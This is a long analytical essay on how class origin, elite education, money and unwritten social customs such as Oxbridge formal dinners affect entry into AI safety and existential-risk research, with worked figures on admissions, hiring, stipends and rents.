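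Among students with equal test scores, those from the bottom 40% of families by income were slightly more likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college than middle-class students, so the disadvantage does not grow steadily as income falls. Poorer children are disadvantaged mainly before they apply, because far fewer of them earn high test scores.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Recent British figures do not adjust for grades. Times Higher Education's *Oxbridge state school intake creeps up after years of declines* (2026) reports that 66.5% of Oxford's British entrants in 2025 came from state schools, down from 68.2% in 2021. At Cambridge the share rose slightly, from 71.6% to 72.5%. Private schools educate about 6.4% of all pupils. If the rest of Oxford's British entrants came from private schools, a private school pupil was about seven times as likely to enter Oxford as a state school pupil.

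Some of that gap must reflect exam results and subject choices, and these figures don't compare students with equal scores, as the American ones do. School type is also a rough measure of class, since the state figures include selective grammar schools in prosperous towns. Eligibility for free school meals is a better sign of low income. Students who had been eligible made up 6.6% of Oxford's intake in 2025, up from 5.3% in 2021 but down from 8.1% in 2024.

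One commenter in the forum debate argued that money also affects who can manage at these universities after they get in. Oxford warned undergraduates not to rely on paid work during term. Cambridge normally expected taught master's students not to work in term, and capped paid work for many research students at ten hours a week. The commenter cited a finding by Oxford's student newspaper, *Cherwell*, that 20% of Oxford students had jobs, compared with 57% nationally. By the commenter's calculation, even the maximum student loan left an Oxford student £2,000 to £5,000 short each year.

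*Cherwell* also estimated that a student would have to work 850 hours a year to cover the gap. That looks too high for a shortfall of this size, because even at £6 an hour that much work would bring in £5,100. Still, a student who must earn during term has a reason to choose a university that makes this easier, whatever her exam results. The commenter acknowledged that many students from low-income families do go to Oxford and Cambridge and manage. Scholarships help some of them, and the exchange included no figures on how many were put off.

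### What Rethink Priorities' staff can show

The most concrete part of the forum debate was about hiring at Rethink Priorities, the organisation that runs the EA Survey. One commenter had helped screen perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 positions there, and had noticed no correlation between an elite background and doing well on test tasks, getting hired or succeeding in the job.

Another commenter was sceptical. Of the 12 people then on the organisation's longtermism team, 5 had been to universities the sceptic considered elite, and 2 more were borderline. If elite graduates had no advantage, about half of all applicants would need to come from such universities, which struck the sceptic as surprisingly many. The first commenter then counted the research and executive teams, found that 13 of 41 people (32%) had attended a top-25 university at some stage, as had 5 of the 12 who managed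 people, and wondered whether these figures undercut the original claim.

They could support almost any conclusion, because nobody knew what share of applicants were elite graduates. Suppose 1,000 people had applied for the 41 jobs:

| Elite share of applicants | Elite applicants hired | Other applicants hired | Elite rate ÷ other rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 13 of 220 (5.9%) | 28 of 780 (3.6%) | 1.65 |
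| 30% | 13 of 300 (4.3%) | 28 of 700 (4.0%) | 1.08 |
| 50% | 13 of 500 (2.6%) | 28 of 500 (5.6%) | 0.46 |

With the same 41 staff, elite graduates could have been 65% more likely to get a job than other applicants, about equally likely, or less than half as likely. These ratios don't depend on the total of 1,000.

The commenter's own comparison figure was 22%, from the 2019 EA Survey. It covered only undergraduate study at the top 20 universities, whereas the staff count covered the top 25 and included master's degrees, doctorates and postdoctoral work, so a like-for-like figure would be higher. The almost 30% in the 2024 survey is a closer match and would imply virtually no advantage. Even that is a guess, because people who apply for research jobs are not a random sample of effective altruists.

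With only 41 people, chance also matters. If 22% of applicants were elite graduates and they had no advantage, a team this size would include 13 or more of them about one time in ten. If 50% of applicants were elite graduates, again with no advantage, the team would include 13 or fewer less than 2% of the time. The staff count is therefore hard to reconcile with an applicant pool that was half elite graduates, hired at the same rate as everyone else, but it is consistent with many other possibilities.

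Knowing the applicants' universities would show hiring rates by university, but not whether a famous university is a sign of ability. The best elite graduates may have had better offers and never applied, which would make those who did apply look ordinary. Rethink Priorities could check more directly by comparing scores on its test tasks, and later performance, across universities. It did not collect applicants' universities for this purpose or judge people on them, which may be fair to applicants but makes the question impossible to answer.

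### Work tests and blind review

An alternative to relying on a university's name is to ask applicants to do a piece of the work. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 130 of whom would do excellent work, even a fairly crude short task would do much better than keeping only the elite graduates. Suppose the task passes 80% of the excellent applicants and 20% of everyone else. It would let through 278 people, 104 of them excellent, while keeping only the elite graduates would let through 300 people, 60 of them excellent.

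After one task, knowing where someone studied would still help an organisation judge their ability, but it would help less with each further task. Half of the elite graduates who passed the first task would be excellent, compared with 31% of the other graduates who passed. Among those who also passed a second task of the same quality, the shares would be 80% and 64%, and after a third pass they would be 94% and 88%. These figures assume that a lucky pass on one task doesn't make a lucky pass on another more likely.

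Tests have drawbacks too, many of which fall on applicants. People with jobs or children have fewer spare evenings for an application as long as yeedrag's to MATS. A short first task, with longer ones only for those who pass, would reduce the problem, as would paying people for the longer tasks.

A work test can also reward preparation. Someone whose university has an AI safety group may already have done similar exercises with friends. A task that first teaches the necessary background would probably be fairer than one that assumes it, though it would take longer.

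Blind review means hiding names, universities and similar details from the person scoring an application. It can stop a scorer from favouring a familiar university, but only if the rest of the application doesn't reveal the same information. The American results on non-academic ratings suggest that hiding the name of a private school would not hide the clubs, prizes and glowing references that came with it. Blind review is likely to work best on a task that all applicants complete under the same conditions.

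Blind assessment also has a drawback for anyone who wants to widen access, because an admissions officer who can't see applicants' circumstances can't give extra weight to those from low-income families. Chetty and colleagues modelled a policy of doing this for low-income applicants with high academic ratings. They estimated that it would admit more students from poorer families, and that more of the class would go on to top earnings or prestigious firms. A fellowship could avoid this problem by scoring the work blind and considering circumstances afterwards.

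There is very little evidence about how this works in AI safety. Selectors already use work tests, but usually alongside references and other material. According to *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!*, Kairos asks prospective mentors for a written application that takes 30 to 45 minutes and decides most cases without a call. This keeps the burden on applicants low, but the process is for mentors rather than the students they help. Kairos has also had to automate much of its screening as applications rise. Its funding announcement does not explain how the automation works or whether an applicant's university counts.

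No AI safety fellowship appears to have published a comparison of blind and ordinary scoring, or shown how well its work tests predict later research. A large programme could do both in a single round. Two people would score each work sample, only one of them seeing the applicant's university, and the programme would compare both scores with supervisors' ratings at the end of the fellowship. If scorers who saw the university gave elite graduates higher marks, but their scores predicted the ratings no better, the programme would have good reason to hide applicants' universities from scorers.

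## Money, time and the freedom to take career risks

Even a fair selection process can only choose among people who could afford to apply. AI safety jobs may pay very well, but many people get one only after months of study, applications and short placements, and they have to pay rent in the meantime. This is easier for people with savings or with relatives who would help if things went wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a lack of money keeps people out of this field. But published stipends and rents show how much cash a newcomer needs and when. Research on American academics also shows the extent to which class origin still matters among people with doctorates.

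### Before the first payment

LASR Labs runs a 13-week programme in London in which teams of three or four write an AI safety paper. The programme has no formal requirements, but LASR Labs expects successful applicants to have some relevant experience, such as a research project, machine learning work in industry or part of a doctorate. People with the right job or a funded doctorate are paid while they gain this experience, but someone changing occupation may have to study unpaid. The average UK room costs £769 a month including bills, according to the flatshare website SpareRoom (2026), so three months of full-time study would cost about £2,300 in rent and bills, on top of lost wages.

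Living with parents removes that cost, and some people who aren't rich can do it. A cleaner's daughter from east London can commute from home to the city's AI safety offices. A surgeon's son from Cumbria would have to move, but his parents can probably pay for a room, whereas her parents may need her to contribute to the rent.

Applicants also have to wait. LASR Labs closed applications on 20 September for the programme starting on 11 January 2027, and planned to make offers in November. Anyone who had left a job to apply faced almost four months without pay, and for much of that time would not know whether they had a place.

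Many newcomers also have to move. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that most respondents lived outside effective altruism's main hubs, with 6.7% in London and 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of the respondents living in Britain, 34.1% had come from another country.

Programmes differ in how much they help with visas. MATS supports applications for the J-1, an American exchange visa, and *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* listed London as a fallback for people who could not get an American visa. LASR Labs pays for flights and supports applications for a British exchange visa, though its announcement doesn't specify who pays the fees. Anthropic requires its fellows to already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Its fellowship pays more than the others, but a researcher in Manila without that right can't accept it, even if her family has substantial savings.

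### Thirteen weeks in London

Someone with no savings who moves to London for the LASR programme will receive £15,000 for living expenses, along with food, office space and flights. The announcement does not list housing among the benefits, and SpareRoom puts the average inner London room at £1,002 a month including bills.

She needs a deposit and the first month's rent before she can move in. The usual limit on deposits is five weeks' rent, according to the estate agent Hamptons, which comes to £1,156 by the formula in Shelter's *Handing over money* (monthly rent × 12 ÷ 52 × 5). Landlords can't ask for more than one month's rent in advance, according to Newham Council's *Renters' Rights Act*, so she needs up to £2,158 on the first day.

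LASR's announcement does not give payment dates, so the table compares three monthly payments of £5,000 made at the end of each month with the same payments made at the start. Both calculations leave out tax and include an assumed £400 a month for transport, her phone and everything else.

| Date | Her balance if paid at the end of each month | Her balance if paid at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January, after deposit and rent | −£2,158 | £2,842 |
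| 10 February | −£2,558 | £2,442 |
| 11 February, after rent | £1,440 | £6,440 |
| 10 March | £1,040 | £6,040 |
| 11 March, after rent | £5,038 | £10,038 |
| 9 April | £9,638 | £9,638 |
| After the deposit comes back | £10,794 | £10,794 |

The stipend is easily large enough, but if it comes at the end of each month, she can't pay for the room on the first day and needs to borrow £2,558 by 10 February. A bigger stipend would not solve this. Hers is already £4,000 more than the £11,000 LASR Labs paid for the previous winter's programme. The increase leaves her much better off in April, but she would have needed to borrow just as much before the first payment on the old stipend, with the same rent and spending. Paying the first instalment on arrival would solve the problem at almost no cost to the programme, apart from the risk that someone takes the money and leaves.

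Many people could cover the shortfall. A parent might lend the money for a month, and borrowing it for that month on a credit card charging 25% a year would add about £53 in interest. Someone in steady work who received an offer in November could save part of the money by January. Covering the shortfall is much harder for an unemployed graduate, or for someone from abroad with no British credit record. Landlords may also want a guarantor, who promises to pay if the tenant doesn't, and a parent with a good income in Britain is an obvious choice.

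Costs rise steeply for anyone who can't live in a shared flat, such as a parent bringing a child. One-bedroom private rents in London averaged £1,620 a month in 2024/25, according to Trust for London's *Monthly rent by sector* (2026). For homes of all sizes, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) puts the average monthly rent in October at £2,350 in London and £1,956 in Oxford, the most expensive local area outside the capital. At £2,350 a month, the deposit and first month's rent come to £5,062, and three months' rent takes nearly half of the LASR stipend. Someone moving into an average room would need much less up front, about £1,800 in Oxford and £1,700 in Cambridge.

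Other programmes pay for housing. The winter 2027 MATS fellowship, based in Berkeley and London, provides $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. If MATS pays these bills directly, a fellow needs hardly any cash to start, even in the San Francisco Bay Area. If it reimburses fellows later, they could face the same shortfall as in the London example. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers £6,000 to £8,000 plus £2,000 for accommodation. The £2,000 nearly covers nine weeks' rent for an average room in inner London.

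### When the fellowship ends

The £10,794 left over from the LASR programme gives a participant time to look for work. If she stays in London and spends £1,700 a month, now that she has to buy her own food, the money will last about six months.

If she also sends her parents £600 a month from January, she will need to borrow £3,158 by 10 February, and what she has left in April will last just under four months. She will have to find a job sooner than everyone else, even though they all receive the same stipend. Debt repayments of the same size would have the same effect.

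Many fellows get an extension. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of fellows who apply get one. About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. Anthropic made full-time offers to 25–50% of the fellows in earlier cohorts, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Some of the others presumably found good jobs elsewhere.

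That still leaves people with nothing lined up, and the next grant or job may also be fixed-term. A safety net lets someone wait for a suitable post. Without one, she may take the first adequate job outside the field, and it will look as though she preferred other work.

### Comfortable families and good salaries

Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research nonprofit connected to effective altruism, has observed that a surprising number of the movement's researchers have highly accomplished parents. Many of the researchers Gooen knows come from fairly affluent and scientific families, or have married into them. Gooen thinks nonprofit work attracts financially secure people because it offers prestige and fulfilment but often modest pay.

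Another member of the movement replied that effective altruism is nothing like the rest of the nonprofit world. The member said that its salaries are above average, that several people they knew had got a pay rise by joining, and that many people in AI earn a lot. Gooen responded that even these salaries are often well below those for similar corporate jobs.

Published pay mostly supports the reply. The LASR stipend is equivalent to £60,000 a year. Anthropic pays its fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, although the fellowship lasts only four months. Someone without family money could live on either. However, both stipends are temporary, and neither shows what staff at small nonprofits earn.

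Good pay doesn't refute what Gooen noticed, though, because Gooen was describing people's parents. A field can pay well and still recruit mainly from comfortable families. Economics is an example. Economists with doctorates tend to earn good money, yet Schultz and Stansbury (2022), in *Socioeconomic Diversity of Economics PhDs*, found that it was the least socioeconomically diverse major field among Americans who completed doctorates between 2010 and 2018:

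| US-born graduates, 2010–18 | Parent with a graduate degree | First-generation graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Economics doctorates | 65% | 14% |
| All doctorates | 50% | 26% |
| Bachelor's degrees | 29% | 44% |

*The Economics Profession's Socioeconomic Diversity Problem* (Stansbury and Schultz, 2023) reports that the gap in socioeconomic diversity between economics and other subjects has grown over five decades. But high pay doesn't always go with educated parents. Business professors also earn a lot, yet *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* found that, among faculty in the eight disciplines it compared, they were the least likely to have a parent with a doctorate (16.6%, compared with 26.0% in computer science).

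Gooen's observation is also limited because it draws on one person's acquaintances, who are not a sample. The member who defended the movement's salaries also asked what the comparison group was, and suspected that the same would be true of professors. That suspicion was correct, since more than half of the American professors in *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* had a parent with a master's degree or a doctorate. Effective altruism's researchers may come from unusually educated families simply because researchers in general do.

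### Whether higher pay lowers the barrier

Pay for newcomers has risen quickly. The monthly stipend at MATS is 28% higher for winter 2027 than for autumn 2026, and LASR's stipend rose by 36% in a year. This helps people without family money save enough to survive a gap between posts, or support relatives without having to leave the field. High salaries elsewhere in technology help too, because an engineer from a poor family can work at an ordinary software company for a few years and build up savings before moving into AI safety.

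But the money comes only after someone has a place. In an invented example, a woman gives up £15,000 in wages to spend six months preparing. She has a 20% chance of getting a job that pays £30,000 a year more than her old one for five years. Her average gain is £30,000 (20% of £150,000), twice what she gives up, so the bet is good on average, but she has an 80% chance of ending up £15,000 poorer.

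If AI companies then raise salaries so that the new job pays £60,000 more, her average gain doubles, but she still loses £15,000 if she fails. She may well accept that risk if she can move back in with her parents, but she probably can't if she would fall behind on rent. Higher salaries may also attract more competitors and reduce her 20% chance. SPAR's applications more than doubled in six months, although pay may have had little to do with it.

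High salaries therefore probably do the most for people who are already in the field or can afford several attempts to enter it. To help others, programmes would have to reduce what people lose by trying, for example by running evening courses or paying the first instalment before rent is due.

### Class origin in academic careers

Research on American universities is the best available evidence on what happens to people from less educated families after they qualify. *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* uses a survey sent to 46,692 tenure-track professors in 1,360 departments between 2017 and 2020. About 15% answered the question on parents' education, and 22.2% of these had a parent with a doctorate, compared with 0.9% of American adults around the time the professors were born. The figure of 25 times comes from this comparison. But a professor usually has two parents, either of whom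 could have the doctorate, whereas the census figure is for individual adults. Allowing for this could lower the ratio to 12.

The professors' families were less unusual in income. The researchers estimated income from the postal areas where the professors grew up, and the median was 24% above the national median. Growing up with someone who understands universities may therefore matter more for becoming a professor than growing up with money. But rich and poor families often share a postal area, so the estimate could easily miss large differences in wealth.

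That survey covered only people who were still professors, and couldn't show whether class origin affected them after they had finished their doctorates. *The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2026) used 1993 to 2021 data from a large official survey of people with American doctorates in science, social science, engineering and health. It compared people with doctorates in the same field from the same university, adjusting for gender, race and country of birth. One group had no parent with a four-year degree. The other had a parent with a graduate degree other than a doctorate, such as a law or medical degree, so that the comparison wouldn't mainly reflect the advantages of having an academic in the family.

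The two groups were equally likely to end up with tenure (a permanent academic post) somewhere, to within about one percentage point. But among those with tenure, first-generation graduates were 10% less likely to be at one of the most research-intensive universities, earned 3% less and reported 5% lower job satisfaction. In a smaller sample of people who had started on the tenure track at the same university, first-generation graduates were 9% less likely to get tenure there or at a similarly ranked university.

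Publications, citations and research awards explained less than a fifth of the gap in getting tenure, and at most two-fifths of the gap in university rank. The estimate for rank is probably too high, because working at a lower-ranked university leaves people less time and money for research. Preferences explained none of the gap in rank, which stayed about the same after adjusting for distance from home and was similar for people with and without children.

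Student debt didn't explain the gap either, but debt is a poor measure of family wealth, because two people with no debt can differ greatly in how much their parents could lend them. The result is therefore only weak evidence that money stops mattering once people have a doctorate.

Stansbury and Rodriguez attribute most of the remaining gap to social and cultural capital, though they could not test this directly. First-generation academics had fewer co-authors per paper, and those co-authors had weaker publication records than expected. In a separate survey of more than 2,000 academics, two-thirds of the first-generation or low-income respondents who felt their background had held them back blamed limited networks or weak mentoring. Only 12% of those invited took part, and people with something to say about class were probably more likely to reply.

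In industry, the sector most relevant to AI companies, first-generation graduates with doctorates earned about 2% less than people from the same doctoral programmes with more educated parents. The gap grew over their careers, and they became increasingly less likely to be managers. Stansbury and Rodriguez found no gap in pay or job satisfaction in government, which also employs AI safety researchers. A doctorate from a famous department therefore probably won't completely cancel the effect of class origin at an AI company, but the American figures are too general to predict the size of the effect.

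These findings are even less informative about getting into AI safety. Everyone in the study had completed a doctorate, often with several years of funding, and the main results concern people at least ten years after that. Many people enter AI safety without a doctorate, through placements that last only a few months, so running out of money could easily matter more for them than it did for these academics.

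## Formal dinners and other unwritten social rules

Stansbury and Rodriguez attributed most of the class gap among American academics to social and cultural capital, but they couldn't observe either directly. Guests can observe both at the formal dinners held by Oxford and Cambridge colleges, some of which existential risk researchers attend. A two-day conference at Magdalene College offered one as an optional extra, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026*. The Better Futures Programme's *Existential Risks (and Hopes)* (2026) describes another, at Downing College in March, where the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), spoke on subjects including engineered pandemics, nuclear conflict and AI.

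Most people in AI safety will probably never attend a formal college dinner, but these dinners are easier to study than a party in San Francisco because colleges have written down many of their customs for newcomers.

### What happens at a formal dinner

Trinity College Postdoc Society's *Formal Halls* explains the dinner customs at one Cambridge college to postdocs (researchers with recent doctorates). Postdocs book a few days ahead and are responsible for the conduct of any guest they bring. Men usually wear a suit and tie, and women wear a dress, a skirt or formal trousers. Dinner starts promptly at 8pm during term, and staff may turn latecomers away.

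Unless the organisers have allocated places, diners fill the seats in order from the end nearest High Table, where the fellows (the college's senior members) eat. Nobody may leave a gap or save a place. Friends who want to sit together have to walk in together, and anyone who comes alone will probably sit beside strangers.

The fellows enter, a gong sounds and everyone stands while a fellow says grace in Latin. Waiters then serve three courses. Diners start eating when their own plate arrives, although many families teach children that it is polite to wait for everyone. They stay in their seats until the end, except in an emergency. High Table usually finishes first, so a second gong interrupts everybody else for a two-word grace. If there is port, diners pass it to the left, and anyone who misses it has to wait until it comes round again.

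Downing College's *Formal Hall dress and conduct* makes gowns compulsory throughout dinner. *Etiquette for Formal Hall Dinners*, from Jesus College, Oxford, requires diners to get permission from the Principal or the senior fellow present to leave early at the end of the meal. Darwin College's *Formal Hall Etiquette* allows guests only if they come with the member who booked for them. The member must explain the customs to them and introduce them to the Master, the head of the college.

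An outsider therefore usually needs to know a member. A conference dinner is more open because people can register for it themselves, but they have to pay for the conference. In 2026 the Magdalene conference cost £60 for students and £120 for everyone else.

### Why a dinner can matter for work

The Future of Humanity Institute may owe its existence partly to a dinner. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) tells how Nick Bostrom, then a postdoc at Oxford, learned from another philosopher that the IT entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research on the future at the university. Bostrom made his case to the development office. According to institute lore, the university liked to seat such donors next to exciting academics at dinner, and Bostrom's talk of existential risk deeply impressed Martin. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for a few people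 at the new institute for three years.

The story is second-hand, and Martin died in 2013. Bostrom can't recall which dinner happened when, and he told Ough that there was no single turning point. Bostrom had also come across Martin before.

If the story is roughly right, being an Oxford academic gave Bostrom a chance that other people with similar ideas did not have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often corresponded with him, had left high school to teach himself and did not belong to a university that could seat him next to a donor at dinner. He still built MIRI, so an Oxford dinner was useful but not essential.

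For a junior researcher, the benefit is more likely to be an hour of a senior person's attention. At CSER's 2024 conference, the first poster session lasted half an hour and the dinner after it lasted an hour and a half, so someone who went home after the posters missed the longer chance to talk.

### How cultural capital works at the table

Suppose the cleaners' daughter and the surgeon's son from the earlier examples both attend the dinner at Magdalene. They are equally good researchers, but only he went to a school with formal meals.

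Some students arrive already knowing the rules of formal dinners, and the others can learn most of them in ten minutes. Churchill College, for example, tells newcomers to start with the outermost cutlery and work inwards. Help in person can be more awkward. In Per Capita Media's class survey of Cambridge students, the writer recalls a first formal dinner where the Master kindly explained the cutlery. The writer needed the explanation, but it also made obvious who had known already. Students can also be unfamiliar with these customs for reasons other than class. An international student, in The Cambridge Student's *Prestige Is a Second Language*, recalls trying to work out what "formal, but warm" meant as a dress code.

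Being at ease at a formal dinner takes longer to learn than the ten minutes needed to read an etiquette page. A guest who is checking which glass other people use has less attention for the conversation. She also has to judge how to talk to someone eminent. *Hall of mirrors* (Reisz, 2011) quotes a City lawyer who learned as a Cambridge student "not to be awestruck, but also not to be obsequious." The lawyer described pretending to be at a Nobel laureate's level while subtly acknowledging the laureate's importance.

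At a formal dinner, a guest's neighbours can't read her papers, so they judge her by how she talks. One student in the Per Capita survey wrote of the embarrassment of mispronouncing words learned "through reading them not hearing them". A self-taught AI researcher could easily mispronounce the name of a theorem for the same reason, and may have read more about it than the person who winces at the mistake.

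Finally, a host with few guest places invites back the people who were good company. The surgeon's son gets more practice and meets more people, so by the next year he may be better at this kind of conversation.

A host can be a good judge of ability and still favour people who are used to formal dinners. In an invented example, 40 newcomers come to dinner, of whom ten are excellent researchers and 30 are ordinary ones. Half of each group are used to formal dinners and feel at ease, while the other half are nervous. The host invites back 80% of the excellent researchers who are at ease and 40% of those who are nervous. For ordinary researchers, the rates are 40% and 20%. In all, 6 of the 10 excellent researchers and 9 of the 30 ordinary ones are invited back. The host has good reason to trust their instinct, because they chose excellent researchers at twice the rate of ordinary ones. Yet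 a nervous excellent researcher had the same 40% chance as an ordinary one who was at ease.

The research supports the early part of this account better than the later part. In *Formal Dining at Cambridge Colleges*, Dacin, Munir and Tracey (2010) concluded that the dinners help maintain the British class system. They interviewed fellows, students, staff and alumni, and observed dinners. According to Reisz, they first thought the rituals were harmless leftovers, then decided that the dinners taught people class roles. One student remembered a head waiter saying that smoking between courses was "for peasants".

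The study used interviews and observation at one university, so it can show what diners learn but not how ending the dinners would affect the class system. It also did not test whether diners mistake their neighbours' social ease for ability.

The lawyer's story can also support the opposite conclusion. If students learn at High Table how to talk to powerful people, a working-class student who attends gains something that her richer classmates may have learned at home. *Holy Hogwarts High Table Is All Class*, Barbeau's summary of the study for business readers, treats this as a benefit of a Cambridge education. Kamal Munir, one of the researchers, told Reisz that he opposed the class system but would include formal dining at a university of his own, with fewer waiters, because it brings together people from different disciplines. Whether the dinners widen or narrow class differences depends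 largely on who attends and how often.

### Working-class students and academics

Research on British universities shows how some people from working-class families experience such places. None of it is about existential risk or AI safety.

In the Per Capita survey, 62% of respondents felt out of place at Cambridge because of their class, and 22% disagreed. Those who strongly agreed called themselves working-class, northern or "under-class", while those who strongly disagreed called themselves middle-class or above, or named no class. Because of money, 42% had been unable to keep up with social life. One student missed a college celebration for people with first-class results because it was held outside term and the student couldn't afford the travel or extra rent.

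Per Capita does not give the number of respondents. A survey about class probably attracted people with strong feelings about it, so the 62% is likely to be too high for Cambridge students in general. The difference between classes is more informative, although working-class students who had settled in happily had little reason to reply.

Some students avoid these events. *'Finding Your People'*, a student essay in Per Capita Media, describes how people rule themselves out of opportunities that seem meant for others. Its writer felt at home on the football pitch and had not been turned away from rowing or debating, which the writer thought were more likely to help someone's career.

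The largest of these studies, *The Intersections of a Working-Class Academic Identity* (Crew, 2024), uses interviews and survey answers collected over five years from 255 working-class academics across Britain. More than three-quarters had parents in manual work, and at most one in ten had parents with a degree.

Only 18 of the 255 worked at elite institutions. *The Impact of Place* (Crew, 2024), a chapter of the same book, reports that these academics tended to try to fit in, though many were also proud of where they came from. Bryan, a research fellow in history, had toned down his accent and become more careful about what he said in front of colleagues. An interview panel at an elite institution once asked Luke, a history professor, how someone from his background would fit in. Academics at newer universities seemed the most content, perhaps because these universities are more welcoming,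 or because people who disliked elite universities had left them or never applied.

Margaret, a lecturer in education at a research-intensive university, said that professors with Oxford or Cambridge backgrounds rejected her research ideas, then praised the same ideas ten minutes later when one of the professors proposed them. If her colleagues remember it the same way, this is a clear case of people judging the speaker instead of the idea. But Crew's respondents were all working-class, so their accounts can't show whether middle-class lecturers have this experience less often. Few of Crew's respondents worked in physics, computing or mathematics, the subjects closest to technical AI safety.

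Informal knowledge affects careers in less visible ways. *For Working-Class Academics*, an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that working-class academics are more likely than average to go straight into permanent jobs. Its writer, who had grown used to economic insecurity, understood why, but thought temporary posts sometimes lead to other networks and opportunities.

### Beard and Levy's study

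One study has examined exclusion in existential risk research directly. SJ Beard, the CSER researcher who co-wrote *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, carried it out with Suzy Levy, a diversity and inclusion consultant, during a Cambridge fellowship.

Beard and Levy began with an open online survey of five short, optional questions. They invited answers from people in the field, from outsiders who knew something about it, and from anyone who felt excluded. Respondents could volunteer for a longer interview. According to CSER, they then carried out a dozen interviews, some of them at the centre. The participants also included researchers and operational staff from other existential risk organisations, and people from advocacy, support and funding bodies.

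In *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, Beard and Levy report many different experiences of marginalisation and exclusion, with "subtle and complex impacts" on the field. Few researchers felt confident dealing with diversity and inclusion, and the field was struggling to respond to high-profile events that were still unfolding.

In CSER's summary, *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, Beard and Levy write that some interviewees struggled to get funding, while others were becoming unwilling to ask certain bodies for it. They thought marginalised people might lose access to social and financial capital as a result, or narrow the scope of their work. Interviewees saw a risk that this was limiting the field's growth and creativity.

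Beard and Levy made recommendations about representation, how researchers construct their studies, funding and leadership, respectful dialogue, and research culture. CSER's director responded that the centre had work to do and made inclusion a key goal of its 2024 conference. CSER also noted that the opinions in the study were Beard and Levy's and not necessarily its own.

Neither the abstract nor CSER's summary mentions class origin, elite universities or formal dinners. The closest topic they mention is the loss of social and financial capital, which could happen to someone from any class. The study therefore supports the claim that some people feel marginal in existential risk research, but not that class is the reason.

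It is also impossible to tell from a dozen interviews how common an experience is. If 20% of people in the field had met a particular barrier, there would be about a 7% chance that none of twelve randomly chosen interviewees had met it. If six of the twelve mentioned it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. The real uncertainty is greater, because people who felt excluded were specifically invited to take part and had good reason to accept. Interviewees may also have been guarded with Beard, who worked in the same small field, though involving Levy, an outsider, may have helped. Interviews are still a good way to find problems that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire, such as people not asking for money they might have received.

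### Country houses, parties and jargon

Effective altruism's informal gatherings have sometimes had grand settings too. In 2022 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, to host workshops and retreats. The house cost about £15 million, and the money came from Open Philanthropy. Critics thought the purchase was strange for a movement that asks donors to compare how much good each pound can do. Defenders replied that owning a venue can be cheaper than repeatedly renting one, and that the charity could sell the house later. Effective Ventures put it up for sale in 2024.

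That argument was mainly about cost and appearances, but a country house could also affect who feels at ease. A retreat lasts for days, so a guest who feels out of place can't go home after dinner. But several days also give a nervous guest time to relax and the others time to get past a first impression. Nobody appears to have compared how people of different class origins felt at Wytham Abbey or at any other retreat in the field.

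In the San Francisco Bay Area, much of the socialising happens at parties. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the AI industry partly by going to them, told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" (someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe) has become a very low-status label in Silicon Valley. She was talking mainly about start-ups and their investors, and said it was less true at the leading AI companies, where many people hold such views. A newcomer who talks about extinction risk might therefore impress one group of guests and embarrass herself with another, and she can't tell from the invitation which group she will be with.

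Sun has also written about AI workers' half-joking fear that people without shares in an AI company will end up in a "permanent underclass". A colleague whose parents clean offices may not find the joke as funny. Most of the workers don't believe it literally, though Sun knows people who took jobs at AI companies partly because of it.

The field also has its own vocabulary. A review by ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance, of the fellowship it ran in Cambridge in 2023 includes a "theory of change" (an explanation of how a programme is supposed to achieve its aims), refers to "cause areas" (problems such as AI or nuclear war) and labels several of its conclusions "medium confidence". It describes some calls between fellows and a speaker as "counterfactually very unlikely", meaning they probably wouldn't have happened without the event.

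These phrases are useful because a reader who sees "weak confidence" knows not to rely too heavily on a claim. But they also make a speaker sound like a member of the group, and someone who says "I'm not sure" may seem less rigorous than someone who says "medium confidence" about the same guess. A student with an internet connection can learn the phrases for free from the field's forums, but can't learn the lawyer's manner with a Nobel laureate that way.

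### When informality and bluntness help

Informal contact can also be one of the most valuable parts of joining the field. ERA's 2023 fellowship brought together 24 researchers for eight weeks, some of whom had never engaged with existential risk before. Many rated their interactions with other fellows as the most important part of the programme. One speaker told fellows to get in touch afterwards, and many did. ERA also paid for dinner on evenings when fellows met to discuss research, and two discussion groups formed.

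ERA tried to make disagreement normal from the start. It told fellows that it had no official line on most questions, encouraged them to challenge speakers, and invited both supporters and critics of effective altruism to speak. A two-day introduction covered the basic ideas, and the fellows with the least background seemed to benefit most.

This account comes from the organisers and covers only people who had already been accepted. The fellows were most satisfied with what they had learned (8.4 out of 10) and less satisfied with their gains in research skills (7.1). ERA acknowledged that most of its planned networking events never happened. It did not compare fellows by class.

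Still, the approach could help someone who is uncomfortable at a formal dinner. The instruction "Tell the speaker why you think she is wrong" is easy to understand, whereas a polite academic may expect a guest to hint at disagreement while complimenting the speaker. People of any class who find it hard to read hints may prefer bluntness.

In an encouraging example from the field's early history, Bostrom took Yudkowsky's arguments seriously and published research with him, although Yudkowsky had no academic standing. Bostrom told Ough that he was looking for "brainpower especially" in the institute's first staff, along with a willingness to work without a clear method. A department that cared more about conventional credentials might have ignored Yudkowsky.

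Bluntness removes some rules of politeness, but the example of one self-taught writer of unusual ability doesn't show that it helps working-class newcomers in general. People who grew up arguing with their parents at dinner have had years of practice. Contradicting a senior researcher is also riskier if your next month's rent depends on that person's reference. And if Margaret's account is accurate, people who think they are judging arguments may still listen more carefully to someone with the right background.

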